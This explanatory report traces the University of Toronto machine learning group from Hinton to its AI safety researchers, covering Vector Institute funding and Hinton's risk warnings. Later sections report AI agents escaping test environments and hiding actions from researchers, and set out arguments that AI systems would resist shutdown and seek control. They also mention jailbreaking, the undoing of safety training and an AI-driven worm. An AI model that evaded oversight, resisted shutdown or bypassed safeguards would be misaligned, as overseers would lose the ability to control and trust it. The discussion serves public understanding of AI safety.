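# The University of Toronto machine learning group: from Geoffrey Hinton to its AI safety researchers

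## The group and its leaders since 1987

The Machine Learning Group at the University of Toronto consists of computer scientists, with colleagues in statistics, who study how computers learn from data. It grew up around Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the university in 1987 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. Several tools of modern AI came out of the group. Its website lists AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012; dropout, which helps keep a network from memorising its training examples; and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts a network as it learns. The website also lists safety among the fundamental questions the group still wants to answer.

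A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training measures the error on some examples, computes the gradient (the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight changes), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. These steps are repeated many times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text, and chatbots such as Claude are built on language models. Nobody writes down the rules that such a model ends up following, which is one reason it is difficult to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This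 problem is called alignment. It is part of AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control.

No good source names a director of the group for any period. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a directorship in London but only professorships in Toronto. Leading the group was informal and meant winning grants, choosing students and working with them. It also helped if the students later returned as professors. Hinton did most of this work in the early years, and several people shared it from about 2000.

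### The Neural Network Research Group

Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to the University of Toronto in July 1987. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made him a fellow of its first research programme and helped to pay for work on neural networks when scepticism about them was widespread (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). According to Onstad (2018), in *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple—they all studied under this guy*, Hinton also left the United States because he disliked that the Department of Defense funded most AI research there. CIFAR offered Hinton, who had never taken a computer science course, academic freedom and a decent salary.

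By the mid-1990s there was a recognisable team, called the Neural Network Research Group. Its old University of Toronto web page is undated, but the mix of current and former students on it suggests 1996 or 1997. The page lists three faculty members (Hinton and two statisticians, Radford Neal and Rob Tibshirani), one postdoctoral fellow, six graduate students and two visitors. The group wanted to find out how the brain learns, produce useful algorithms, and work out how neural networks relate to other statistical methods. One project turned hand gestures into speech, and another produced Xerion, a neural network simulator for which Hinton had won a three-year federal grant of $175,800 in 1990.

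The third aim, the statistical one, shaped much of the group's best work. One example is the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Richard Zemel published in 1995, a year after Neal and Zemel had finished doctorates under Hinton. It was designed to learn from unlabelled data. Suppose a network generates images from the top down, picking hidden causes, such as a digit and its slant, and turning them into pixels. Training it on a real image requires knowing which causes probably produced that image, but there are usually far too many possible combinations to search. The Helmholtz machine therefore has a second network, running from the bottom up, that guesses the causes.

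Each network can then provide training targets for the other. In the wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton, Dayan, Brendan Frey and Neal published in the same year, the "wake" phase runs the bottom-up network on real data to estimate its causes, then adjusts the top-down weights to make those causes more likely to produce that data. In the "sleep" phase, the top-down network generates both causes and data. Because the causes are known, the algorithm can adjust the bottom-up weights to recover them more accurately from the data. The estimates remain approximate, but the method avoids the search. Each of the two papers has four authors, and Hinton is first on only one. This fits former students' recollections, in Onstad's profile, that Hinton worked alongside them rather than delegating tasks.

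### Neal and the infinite network

Neal's doctoral thesis took on a piece of advice that practitioners of the time followed: if you have little data, use a small network. Take a network with one layer of H hidden units (the units between input and output). Its output for an input x is

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x),

where h_j(x) is the value of hidden unit j, the v's are the output weights and b is a constant offset. Now draw all the weights at random, before any training. What sort of function comes out?

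If the output weights have the same spread whatever the size of the network, the variance of the network's output grows with the number of hidden units, H, because the output is a sum of H random terms. Neal's remedy was to shrink the weights as H grows, making them independent with mean zero and variance ω²/H. Each term then has variance (ω²/H) × E[h(x)²], where E means the average over random weights into the hidden unit. Adding the H independent terms cancels the H, so the total variance is ω² × E[h(x)²] however large the network is. In the lecture notes *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, Neal (2012) gives the same rule in terms of standard deviations, which have to be divided by the square root of the number of hidden units.

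By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions with finite variance approaches a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The offset b is also Gaussian, so f(x) approaches a Gaussian. By the same argument, the outputs at several inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, where the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is ω² × E[h(x)h(x′)] plus the variance of b. A random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, so the random network approaches a Gaussian process as H grows.

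A Bayesian learner uses these random functions as its prior, which describes how plausible different functions are before it sees any data. After seeing the data, it averages the predictions of all settings of the weights instead of picking the single best one. Settings count for more if they were plausible under the prior and fit the data well. With Neal's scaling, the prior over functions converges as the network grows. Going from a thousand hidden units to a million barely changes it, so the extra units don't make the learner more prone to fitting noise. The prior and the averaging guard against overfitting, so having few data points is no reason to choose a small network.

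Neal also made a positive case for large networks. In a later talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) observed that the real function is seldom "a sum of three tanh functions" (tanh is a common formula for a hidden unit), so a small network describes the world badly even when data are scarce. In the abstract of his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) had already reported good results on small data sets from large networks with suitably scaled priors.

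Neal pointed out several limits of the argument. It does not cover a network that settles on the weights with the lowest error, and Neal expected a large network trained that way to overfit drastically. Modern networks are huge, and people train them by gradient descent with various additions, without Bayesian averaging. In his 2022 slides, Neal lists these practices and then asks, "But why does it work?" Each output weight also shrinks towards zero in the limit, so no individual hidden unit matters and the network cannot pick out distinctive features of the data. Neal's thesis had explored priors with heavier tails, under which a few units keep large weights and can act as features, but the mathematics is much harder. If the covariance has a known formula, one can skip the network. Chris Williams, another of Hinton's doctoral students, worked out such formulas for certain networks. In *Computing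 with infinite networks*, he described Neal's result as an existence proof that had left that calculation open.

Averaging over all weights also takes a lot of computing, because it requires moving step by step through the space of possible networks and collecting samples. In 2022 Neal did this for an image classifier with 239,370 weights and biases, and 500 steps took 11 days on one graphics processor. The theory has lasted better than the method. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the limit from one hidden layer to many, and theorists were still using it as a starting point in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

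Neal stayed in Toronto, where he held a Canada Research Chair and taught in statistics and computer science. The University of Toronto's *Radford Neal* page now lists him as professor emeritus in statistics, with a cross-appointment in computer science.

### London, and a second generation

In July 1998 Hinton left to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, with £10 million from the Gatsby Foundation for ten years. He was away until the autumn of 2001, and no source names anyone who led the group in his absence. He seems to have kept supervising Toronto students from London. Andrew Brown, Sageev Oore, Alberto Paccanaro and Brian Sallans, all graduate students on the 1990s web page, completed their doctorates in 2002, and all four are on Hinton's list of advisees.

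Zemel returned to Toronto during this gap. After his doctorate there and postdoctoral posts at the Salk Institute and Carnegie Mellon, he had taught at the University of Arizona from 1996. Columbia Engineering's *Richard Zemel* page lists him as an assistant professor in Toronto from 2000, with promotions in 2001 and 2009. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC), on its page *Dr. Richard Zemel*, credits him with helping to build one of the finest machine learning groups in the world. The praise reads like an award citation, but the page also lists 19 doctoral graduates and eight postdoctoral fellows.

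Hinton returned to a Canada Research Chair worth $200,000 a year for seven years, and from 2004 he also directed a CIFAR programme on neural computation. The university gave him its highest academic rank, University Professor, in 2006. But the group now had several professors. Hinton and Zemel jointly held a federal grant from 2008. Iain Murray, a postdoctoral fellow in those years, wrote on the university page *Iain Murray* that Hinton, Neal and Sam Roweis, another Toronto machine learning professor, had jointly supported his position.

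Hinton's part in hiring is harder to trace, because departments appoint professors and no record shows that he had a formal say. But Neal and Zemel had both been his doctoral students before Toronto hired them, and so had Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who finished his doctorate in 2009 and later became an assistant professor there.

### AlexNet and the sale to Google

Ilya Sutskever, a student in the 2000s, remembered about ten people working in a field with few jobs and little money. "We were outsiders," he told Onstad, "but we also felt like we had a rare insight."

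The change came partly from hardware, as John DiMarco, who ran the department's computing, describes in *Research Computing at Computer Science Toronto and the Rise of AI* (2023). Until early 2009 the group ran its experiments on ordinary processors. Then it tried graphics processors, which were designed for drawing video games and can do many simple calculations at once. The server versions cost many thousands of dollars each. Gaming cards could run the same software and were cheap enough to buy in numbers, so Relu Patrascu, the group's system administrator, built machines around them and improvised the cooling. The group's computing work ran about 30 times faster. In the same year Hinton's student George Dahl showed that deep networks, which have many layers, worked well for recognising speech.

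In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The main measure counted an error when the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a gap too large to attribute to tuning.

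AlexNet had about 60 million weights, or about fifty for each training image. This was far too many by the rule Neal had argued against in 1994. The team relied on dropout, which switches off random units during training so that none depends too much on the others, and on altered copies of the training images, rather than on Neal's method.

In November 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, and in March 2013 they sold its intellectual property to Google. Hinton joined Google half-time that month and resigned in 2023.

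The group has influenced industry mostly through members who founded companies or led research at them. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and, as its chief scientist, led the design of its GPT language models, according to DiMarco; he left the company in 2024. Yann LeCun, a postdoctoral fellow under Hinton in the 1980s, later headed AI research at Facebook, and Salakhutdinov became Apple's director of AI research. Frey, co-author of the wake-sleep paper, founded Deep Genomics, which applies deep learning to DNA. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* gives short accounts of all four.

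### Zemel's work on fairness

While deep learning was taking off, Zemel was doing early work on how learning systems can discriminate against people. A program that learns from past lending or hiring decisions can learn the discrimination in them. Removing sex or race from the data does not solve this, because other data, such as a postcode, often reveals the same information.

*Learning Fair Representations*, which Zemel, Yu Wu, Kevin Swersky and colleagues published in 2013, proposed to re-describe each person before any decision takes place. The method learns a small set of prototypes, typical profiles of a kind, and replaces a person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to each. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

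- the difference between the protected group and everyone else in their average probability of belonging to each prototype;
- the error in reconstructing the original record from the prototypes;
- the error in predicting the outcome of interest, such as whether someone will repay a loan.

Putting more weight on the first term hides group membership better but tends to reduce accuracy, and putting more on the other two does the reverse. A description that carried no information would be perfectly fair by the first term but useless to a lender. Whoever sets the weights decides how to balance the terms, which seems right to the extent that the choice is political. The method defines fairness as equality between group averages, so someone who thinks fairness means equal error rates will want a different first term.

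The paper won a Test of Time Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Columbia University credits it with establishing machine learning and fairness as a subfield.

### After Hinton's retirement

Hinton became an emeritus professor in 2014. The 2024 CV gives the month as January, while an earlier *Curriculum Vitae* (Hinton, 2015) gives July. The retirement was gradual, and Hinton's students kept completing doctorates for several years. The last one listed is Jimmy Ba, a co-inventor of the Adam optimizer, who finished in 2018.

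New professors arrived around 2016, including David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, who had been a postdoctoral fellow at Toronto. Both later turned to AI safety. A photograph in Toronto Global's *The Vector Effect* shows them with Zemel, Frey and Raquel Urtasun as founding members of the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit AI research institute that opened in Toronto in 2017. By then Zemel spoke for the group in public. In the University of Toronto's *Vector Institute points to Toronto as the global hot spot*, Zemel, who was also the new institute's research director, explains what Vector would mean for the university's machine learning researchers.

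From this point, Vector also sponsored hiring. The University of Toronto and Vector together announced that they had recruited Jakob Foerster and Chris Maddison, with Maddison taking a joint post in computer science and statistics. Maddison had taken a master's degree under Hinton, so the old pattern of bringing back former students had not entirely ended.

Zemel left for Columbia University in New York in 2021, at first on leave from Toronto, and now directs an institute there on artificial and natural intelligence. He has no obvious successor as leader of the Toronto group. The group's website lists no director to contact. Questions about a project go to the professor concerned, and all other inquiries go to the Department of Computer Science.

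## The Vector Institute and who pays for the group's work

The Vector Institute opened in March 2017 because its founders feared that Canada would train AI researchers and then lose them. Soaring salaries favoured big companies such as Google and Facebook, according to Research Money's *Vector Institute aims to play key role in Canada’s bid*, and Hinton was already splitting his time between Google and the university. Jordan Jacobs, one of the institute's first directors, put demand at up to 5,000 people when Canada was producing 500 a year. On launch day, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said, "We can't afford to lose that competitive advantage," according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched*.

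Hinton's own public argument was less about salaries. In the Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017), he said it was time for Canada to lead research on neural networks and use them in fields such as health care. Two years later, at a symposium in his honour, he credited his start in the field to funding that let him do research full time (Vector Institute, *AI community celebrates Dr. Geoffrey Hinton at Evolution of Deep Learning Symposium*, 2019).

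Under the plan, researchers could work for companies while staying in Toronto. Hinton became the Vector Institute's chief scientific advisor while managing Google's new Brain Team in the city (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2017). Google was also one of the institute's first sponsors.

### Where the money comes from

Ontario committed $50 million to the Vector Institute (sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise), and more than 30 companies pledged about $85 million over ten years. Eleven of the companies, including Google, Nvidia and four large banks, pledged $5 million each, and another eleven pledged $2.5 million each. The federal finance minister promised another $40 million to $50 million from a $125 million national AI strategy, which also supported institutes in Montreal and Edmonton. The Vector Institute now gives its founding total as $135 million, which matches the sum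 of the Ontario and company money and so seems to leave out the federal share.

The most recent audited accounts, in the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, cover the year to March 2025. Revenue was $36.9 million.

| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government, through CIFAR | $9.1 million | Research and education, including the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs |
| Federal government, industry department | $5.0 million | Helping companies to use and sell AI |
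| Ontario | $8.1 million | Core programmes, scholarships, master's degrees and health projects |
| Company sponsors | $9.1 million | Joint projects and other programmes for industry |
| Investments and other income | $5.5 million | No stated purpose |

Vector spent $42.7 million, leaving a deficit of $5.9 million after a surplus the year before. A new cost of $5.4 million for a national computing project was nearly as large as the deficit. Vector spent more on helping businesses and hospitals adopt AI ($15.5 million across four budget lines) than on research operations and academic partnerships ($12.6 million).

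That fits what the funders want. Ontario presented its grant as part of a strategy for a highly skilled workforce, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Ontario Opens World-Leading Artificial Intelligence Institute*. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the expected results of the industry department's funding as new inventions, wider use of AI, better-trained employees, and economic and social benefits. Sponsors get projects and recruits. The bank RBC counts 30 applied AI projects and 200 specialists hired from Vector's network in nine years. AI safety is not among these expected returns, although nothing in them rules it out.

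Vector's website lists about 140 staff, including interns, and most of them work on engineering, industry projects or administration. The research community is much larger, at 1,488 people according to the institute's *Annual report 2025-26*. It includes 57 faculty members, 136 faculty affiliates and 119 postdoctoral fellows, and the rest are students. Many people in this community are at other universities, some as far away as British Columbia.

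### What a professor gets

The university employs the professor and admits the graduate students. Vector adds research staff, computing and colleagues from other institutions. Some master's students arrive with a $17,500 Vector scholarship, which 120 people received for 2025-26. That year Vector also launched Killarney, a computing cluster that tripled the capacity available to its researchers. The Government of Canada says the federal agreement behind Killarney is meant to fill "immediate capacity gaps" for researchers and industry. The university also has its own money for expanding Canada's AI computing capacity, which its *VPRI Annual Reports* page lists as $42.5 million in 2025.

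CIFAR funds the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, five-year awards that help universities and institutes pay for professors and their laboratories. In May 2026 it committed the last $24 million of the programme's $162.2 million to 42 new or renewed chairs, according to *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). That averages about $570,000 per chair, or $114,000 a year, which would pay for a few graduate students and some equipment but is tiny compared with the budget of a company that trains large language models.

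### Who has run it

Hinton has been the Vector Institute's chief scientific advisor since 2017, but the post seems to involve little or no management. The institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* profile gives his title but lists no duties, and the latest annual report does not list him on the board or the leadership team. His visible contributions have been public appearances, such as speaking for the institute at its launch and lecturing at the 2019 symposium.

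The research director's job has changed hands more often. Zemel held it first. Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, took over temporarily in August 2021 and permanently a year later, according to the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022). Daniel Roy became co-director in 2023 and then research director, and Pascal Poupart has been interim research director since January 2026. Vector has also advertised for a scientific director to shape its research and report to the chief executive (the Vector Institute's *Scientific Director*). The chief executive, Glenda Crisp, was appointed in April 2025 (GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*).

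### Who pays for Grosse and Duvenaud

Six organisations support Roger Grosse. Three are the university, Vector and CIFAR. The others are the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto institute created through a 2019 gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman; Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy; and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. Duvenaud has similar backers, but he is no longer at Anthropic.

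| Post or funder | What it supports | Grosse | Duvenaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto | Teaching, research and supervision | Associate professor, computer science | Associate professor, computer science and statistics |
| Vector Institute | Computing and a research community | Founding member | Founding member |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Research and laboratory costs | Holder | Holder, renewed in May 2026 |
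| Schwartz Reisman Chair | Research and public discussion of technology and society | 2024–29 | 2024–29 |
| Schmidt Sciences fellowship | Two technical problems in AI safety | Senior fellow, chosen in 2024 | None listed |
| Anthropic | The company's own alignment research | Current staff member | Sabbatical, 2023–24 |

The fellowship has the most specific purpose. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* describes two problems that stand in the way of a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe to use. The first is finding out what a given stage of training changed in a model. The second is finding rare behaviours, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or at least putting an upper limit on their probability. At Anthropic, Grosse works on training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. This overlaps with his fellowship work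 because it is one way to learn what training changed.

Duvenaud led Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team during his sabbatical, according to *David Duvenaud*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He is also a director of the AI Safety Foundation and an adviser to AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent auditing of AI companies, and he has advised the Toronto AI company Cohere. His department at the University of Toronto reports that he joined the federal government's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group in 2025.

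David Lie, a computer security researcher, directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and Hinton is its strategic advisor. The institute's *Who We Are* lists Duvenaud as the holder of a chair. His department and MATS both call him "co-chair", which probably means that he and Grosse each hold one of the two Schwartz Reisman Chairs. LawZero's *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the AI safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, mistakenly calls him the institute's co-director.

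### Vector's work on AI safety

Vector's accounts don't list safety spending separately, so its projects and people are the best guide to how much safety work it does. Two projects stand out in the 2025-26 report. HumaniBench tests models for fairness, empathy, inclusion and ethical reasoning, and Vector's engineers found biases in nearly all the leading models they tried, especially over age, race and language. The State of Evaluation study ran 11 leading models through 16 sets of tests and published the code so outsiders can repeat the comparison. Both are useful to a hospital or bank choosing a model, but neither is mainly about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

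Some Vector members also belong to the research programme that CIFAR runs for the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to the Vector Institute's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2026), the Toronto computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot became the programme's co-director and the Toronto computer scientist Sheila McIlraith joined its research council. Nine people from Vector joined the programme in 2025-26, including McIlraith, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and four postdoctoral fellows. That is very few out of 1,488, though the count leaves out Grosse, Duvenaud and anyone else whose safety research has other funding. Tim Rudner, one of the university's newer safety researchers, is on neither of Vector's faculty lists for that year.

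Some of Vector's work goes in the other direction. Jeff Clune, a faculty member in British Columbia, built a system that carries out research on its own, from the idea to the finished paper. He has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build self-improving AI. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Clune sits on the same federal safety advisory group as Duvenaud, and CIFAR renewed both researchers' chairs in the same batch.

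Papernot has made the most concrete proposal. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (September 2026), he called for universities to test new models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them. He argued that computer systems today have just enough protection to make many attacks not worth the trouble, and that AI upsets this balance by making attacks easier. Testing before release matters most for models that anyone can download, because a company cannot recall them afterward. In June, his laboratory had shown that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads and steals computing power from the machines it takes over. The team published the result to give defenders time to prepare.

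### Has Vector kept researchers in Toronto?

Of the employed graduates of master's programmes that Vector recognises, 91 per cent stayed in Ontario. That share is high, but the programmes include business degrees, and most of their students were never likely to get an offer from a laboratory in San Francisco. There is also no comparable figure for similar graduates without a link to Vector.

The record is mixed for professors. Grosse, Duvenaud and Maddison are still in Toronto. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Schwartz Reisman Faculty Affiliates Duvenaud and Zemel named Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* announced that Zemel had won a chair for 2021, from a programme set up partly to retain existing talent. He left for New York that year. Vector's latest report still includes him among its 57 faculty members and 41 CIFAR chairs, so those totals don't show how many of these researchers live in Canada.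 Jakob Foerster, another Vector recruit, has moved to Oxford.

Elissa Strome, who runs the chairs programme at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that some leading researchers turn down Silicon Valley money for the quality of life in Canada and the chance to join a network of colleagues. That is plausible, but she was also asking for more money. In July 2025, CIFAR and the three national institutes had requested another $186 million, warning that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers. By May 2026 the government had not agreed. The university still thinks it takes exceptional sums to attract a star. It and Google have each put up $10 million for a Hinton Chair in AI, according to BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair*.

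Vector has probably made it easier for professors to stay at Toronto, mainly by adding computing and colleagues that one department could not afford. Nobody knows how many would have left without it. Professors can also now work for a company without leaving the university, as Grosse can at Anthropic.

### Working for an AI company

The argument for such double posts is that they give academics access to the largest models, the training data and the records of how training went, which companies have and university researchers usually don't. Academics also contribute something in return. Grosse said in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that universities can pursue questions that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" but would help safety work at many organisations.

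There is some evidence that the arrangement does not silence people. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which Grosse and Duvenaud wrote with Anthropic staff, described a way round the safety training of commercial chatbots, including Anthropic's. The paper appears on the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* profile. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic had agreed to publish it. Outsiders would not see results that a company preferred to keep private.

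One argument against such company ties is that money and loyalty give an employee reasons to want the company to do well, and the public may not know about the connection. Grosse's website and Schmidt Sciences both list Anthropic among his affiliations, but his Vector profile does not, a lapse Vector could easily fix. Google and Nvidia are top-level sponsors of Vector, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not on its list of sponsors.

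How much this matters depends on the work. If Grosse publishes a method for tracing behaviour to training data, other researchers can test it on their own models, and his employer hardly affects whether it works. A judgement that a new Claude model is safe to release is different, because outsiders often can't check it and the company has a large stake in the answer. This problem is common across the field. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they choose. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found similar doubts about independence even as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

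Papernot's university testers would avoid the problem of being employed by the companies they test, but they would still need those companies to give them access, and the companies' terms can also constrain them. In September 2026, Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for placing outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

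## Hinton's warnings about AI since 2023

In May 2023 Hinton, then 75, resigned from Google. According to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, he wanted to talk about the potential dangers of AI. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, later reported that he had told The New York Times he regretted his life's work on the technology. He wanted to speak without worrying about how his words would affect Google, which he said had acted responsibly, and he was not resigning in protest.

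Hinton had changed his mind about two things. For most of his career he and his peers had assumed that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, according to his account in Field (2026), *‘Sock puppets’*. He had also thought this was at least 30 to 50 years away. Then language models began to do things he had not expected so soon, such as explaining why a joke is funny. In his last research at Google, he looked for ways to run neural networks on cheap analogue hardware, which works more like a brain, and came to think that digital machines had an advantage no brain could match. Roger Grosse had also encouraged him to take an interest in safety several years earlier, Hinton told a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026).

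Hinton usually begins by arguing that language models understand what they read. As he explained to the senators, a model turns each word into thousands of features (a cat has whiskers, hunts and makes a good pet). The model then adjusts the features of nearby words until they fit together, and uses them to predict the next word. He thinks people understand sentences in much the same way. Researchers who see understanding as a kind of logic disagree. But his warnings depend less on this argument than he suggests, because a system that can plan and carry out a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not it understands anything in the human sense.

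### What digital copies can share

The advantage that struck Hinton comes from copying. A company can copy a trained network's weights and run exactly the same network on thousands of machines. During training, each copy reads different data and computes its own gradient. The machines average these and make the same change to every copy:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N,

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N copies and η is a small step size. Every copy has now learned from data that only one of them read. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to talk instead.

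In a June 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information and that people exchange about 10 bits a second at best, while copies of a large model exchange trillions. For example, if a model has a trillion weights and the machines use 16 bits for each number, sharing a single gradient means sending 16 trillion bits.

The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, however. Much of a gradient is redundant, and engineers have trained networks while discarding most of it. A sentence can convey far more than 100 bits' worth to a listener who already knows the subject. Language models also need vastly more text than a child hears, so some of the bandwidth makes up for slow learning. Copies that are answering users' questions normally run with fixed weights, so they don't pool what they learn from each conversation. Still, a company can store everything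 a model has learned and start the next one from there, while every human student starts nearly from scratch. This is enough to support Hinton's claim that digital systems could overtake people, but not to predict when they would do so or how they would then act.

### Goals, subgoals and control

Hinton worries about how AI systems might carry out ordinary instructions. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) summarises in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He suggested that a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

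More intelligence removes the crude version of the problem, but some intermediate steps, or subgoals, still help with almost any goal. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. More control over money, computers or people usually helps too. Hinton thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, simply because that is how to get things done.

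Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagrees. He argues that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have only the drives its engineers gave it. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a good reply because it doesn't depend on an evolved drive to dominate. But it shows only that control would be useful to a system. Whether the system actually seeks control depends on how far ahead it plans and what its training has discouraged.

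LeCun has also said that language models are too limited to be a threat and lack even a cat's grasp of the physical world. That objection looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI agents have since escaped from test environments, worked together and hidden their actions from researchers. Those agents were pursuing tasks people had given them, and nothing suggests they had a long-term plan to take power. But they did treat human restrictions as obstacles, which had once seemed the most far-fetched part of Hinton's argument.

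### Supervising something more intelligent

Hinton doubts that people could supervise an AI system more intelligent than themselves. In Toronto in November 2026, he said that nature has few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and he compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

The analogy of the five-year-old and the adult is weak because intelligence is only one source of power, and many people take orders from a boss less clever than they are. People also choose how an AI system is trained, whereas the five-year-old did not design the adult, so they might be able to make the system want to cooperate. Whether they can depends on how well training can instil a goal.

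One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training adjusts the model so that its answers score well. Field reports that Hinton and Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, regard it as a temporary fix. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. They behave differently only when the work is too difficult to check, and by then people can't use the ratings to tell which model they have.

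That seems correct as a statement about what ratings can prove, but it does not show that training usually produces the wrong goal, and chatbots trained this way are helpful most of the time. Hinton also argues that the training is shallow. He told the Canadian senators that users can trick a model into giving answers it has learned to refuse, and that anyone who can download a model's weights can easily undo its safety training.

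### What "10 to 20 per cent" means

Newspapers often quote Hinton as putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but he has given that figure for different events over different periods.

| Date | Where | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | BBC radio | 10 to 20 per cent | AI causes human extinction within 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS television | 10 to 20 per cent | AI takes control from people, with no date given |
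| September 2026 | BBC | 10 per cent is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity, with no date given |

The first two rows are different forecasts, because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the September figure of 10 per cent in ten years would become 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, in 30 years, which is higher than the whole range Hinton gave in 2024. But the risk may not be spread evenly, and he was responding to a figure from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), Hinton added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

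Hinton's usual estimate of the existential risk from AI, 10 to 20 per cent, is adjusted for other people's opinions. In 2024 he said that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but quoted the lower figure to take account of people he respected who were less worried. That is a reasonable way to treat disagreement among experts, but readers who average his figure with those of his colleagues count the colleagues' views twice.

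In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the estimate "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Both men's remarks appear in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

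Huang is right that the number is not based on data, and Hinton had said much the same to the BBC. The risk of a bus crash can be estimated from past crashes, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence. The bus comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI, which could include better medicine and education. But Hinton's reply does not depend on a precise figure. Anyone who wants to carry on regardless needs a reason to think the risk is far below 10 per cent, and the lack of data is not one. Huang also has a lot to lose if companies buy fewer chips. Even so, he said in the same interview that AI labs should not release systems they do not control, which is close to what Hinton wants.

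Hinton's best-known failed prediction concerns radiologists. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training them, because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. When a member of a Senate of Canada committee raised this in February 2026, Hinton agreed that it had not come true. He said radiologists now work with AI, and together they interpret many more images. Health care can absorb nearly as much work as people can supply, so cheaper readings led to more scans rather than fewer jobs. He still expects mass unemployment in fields such as call centres, where he thinks AI will soon do the job better.

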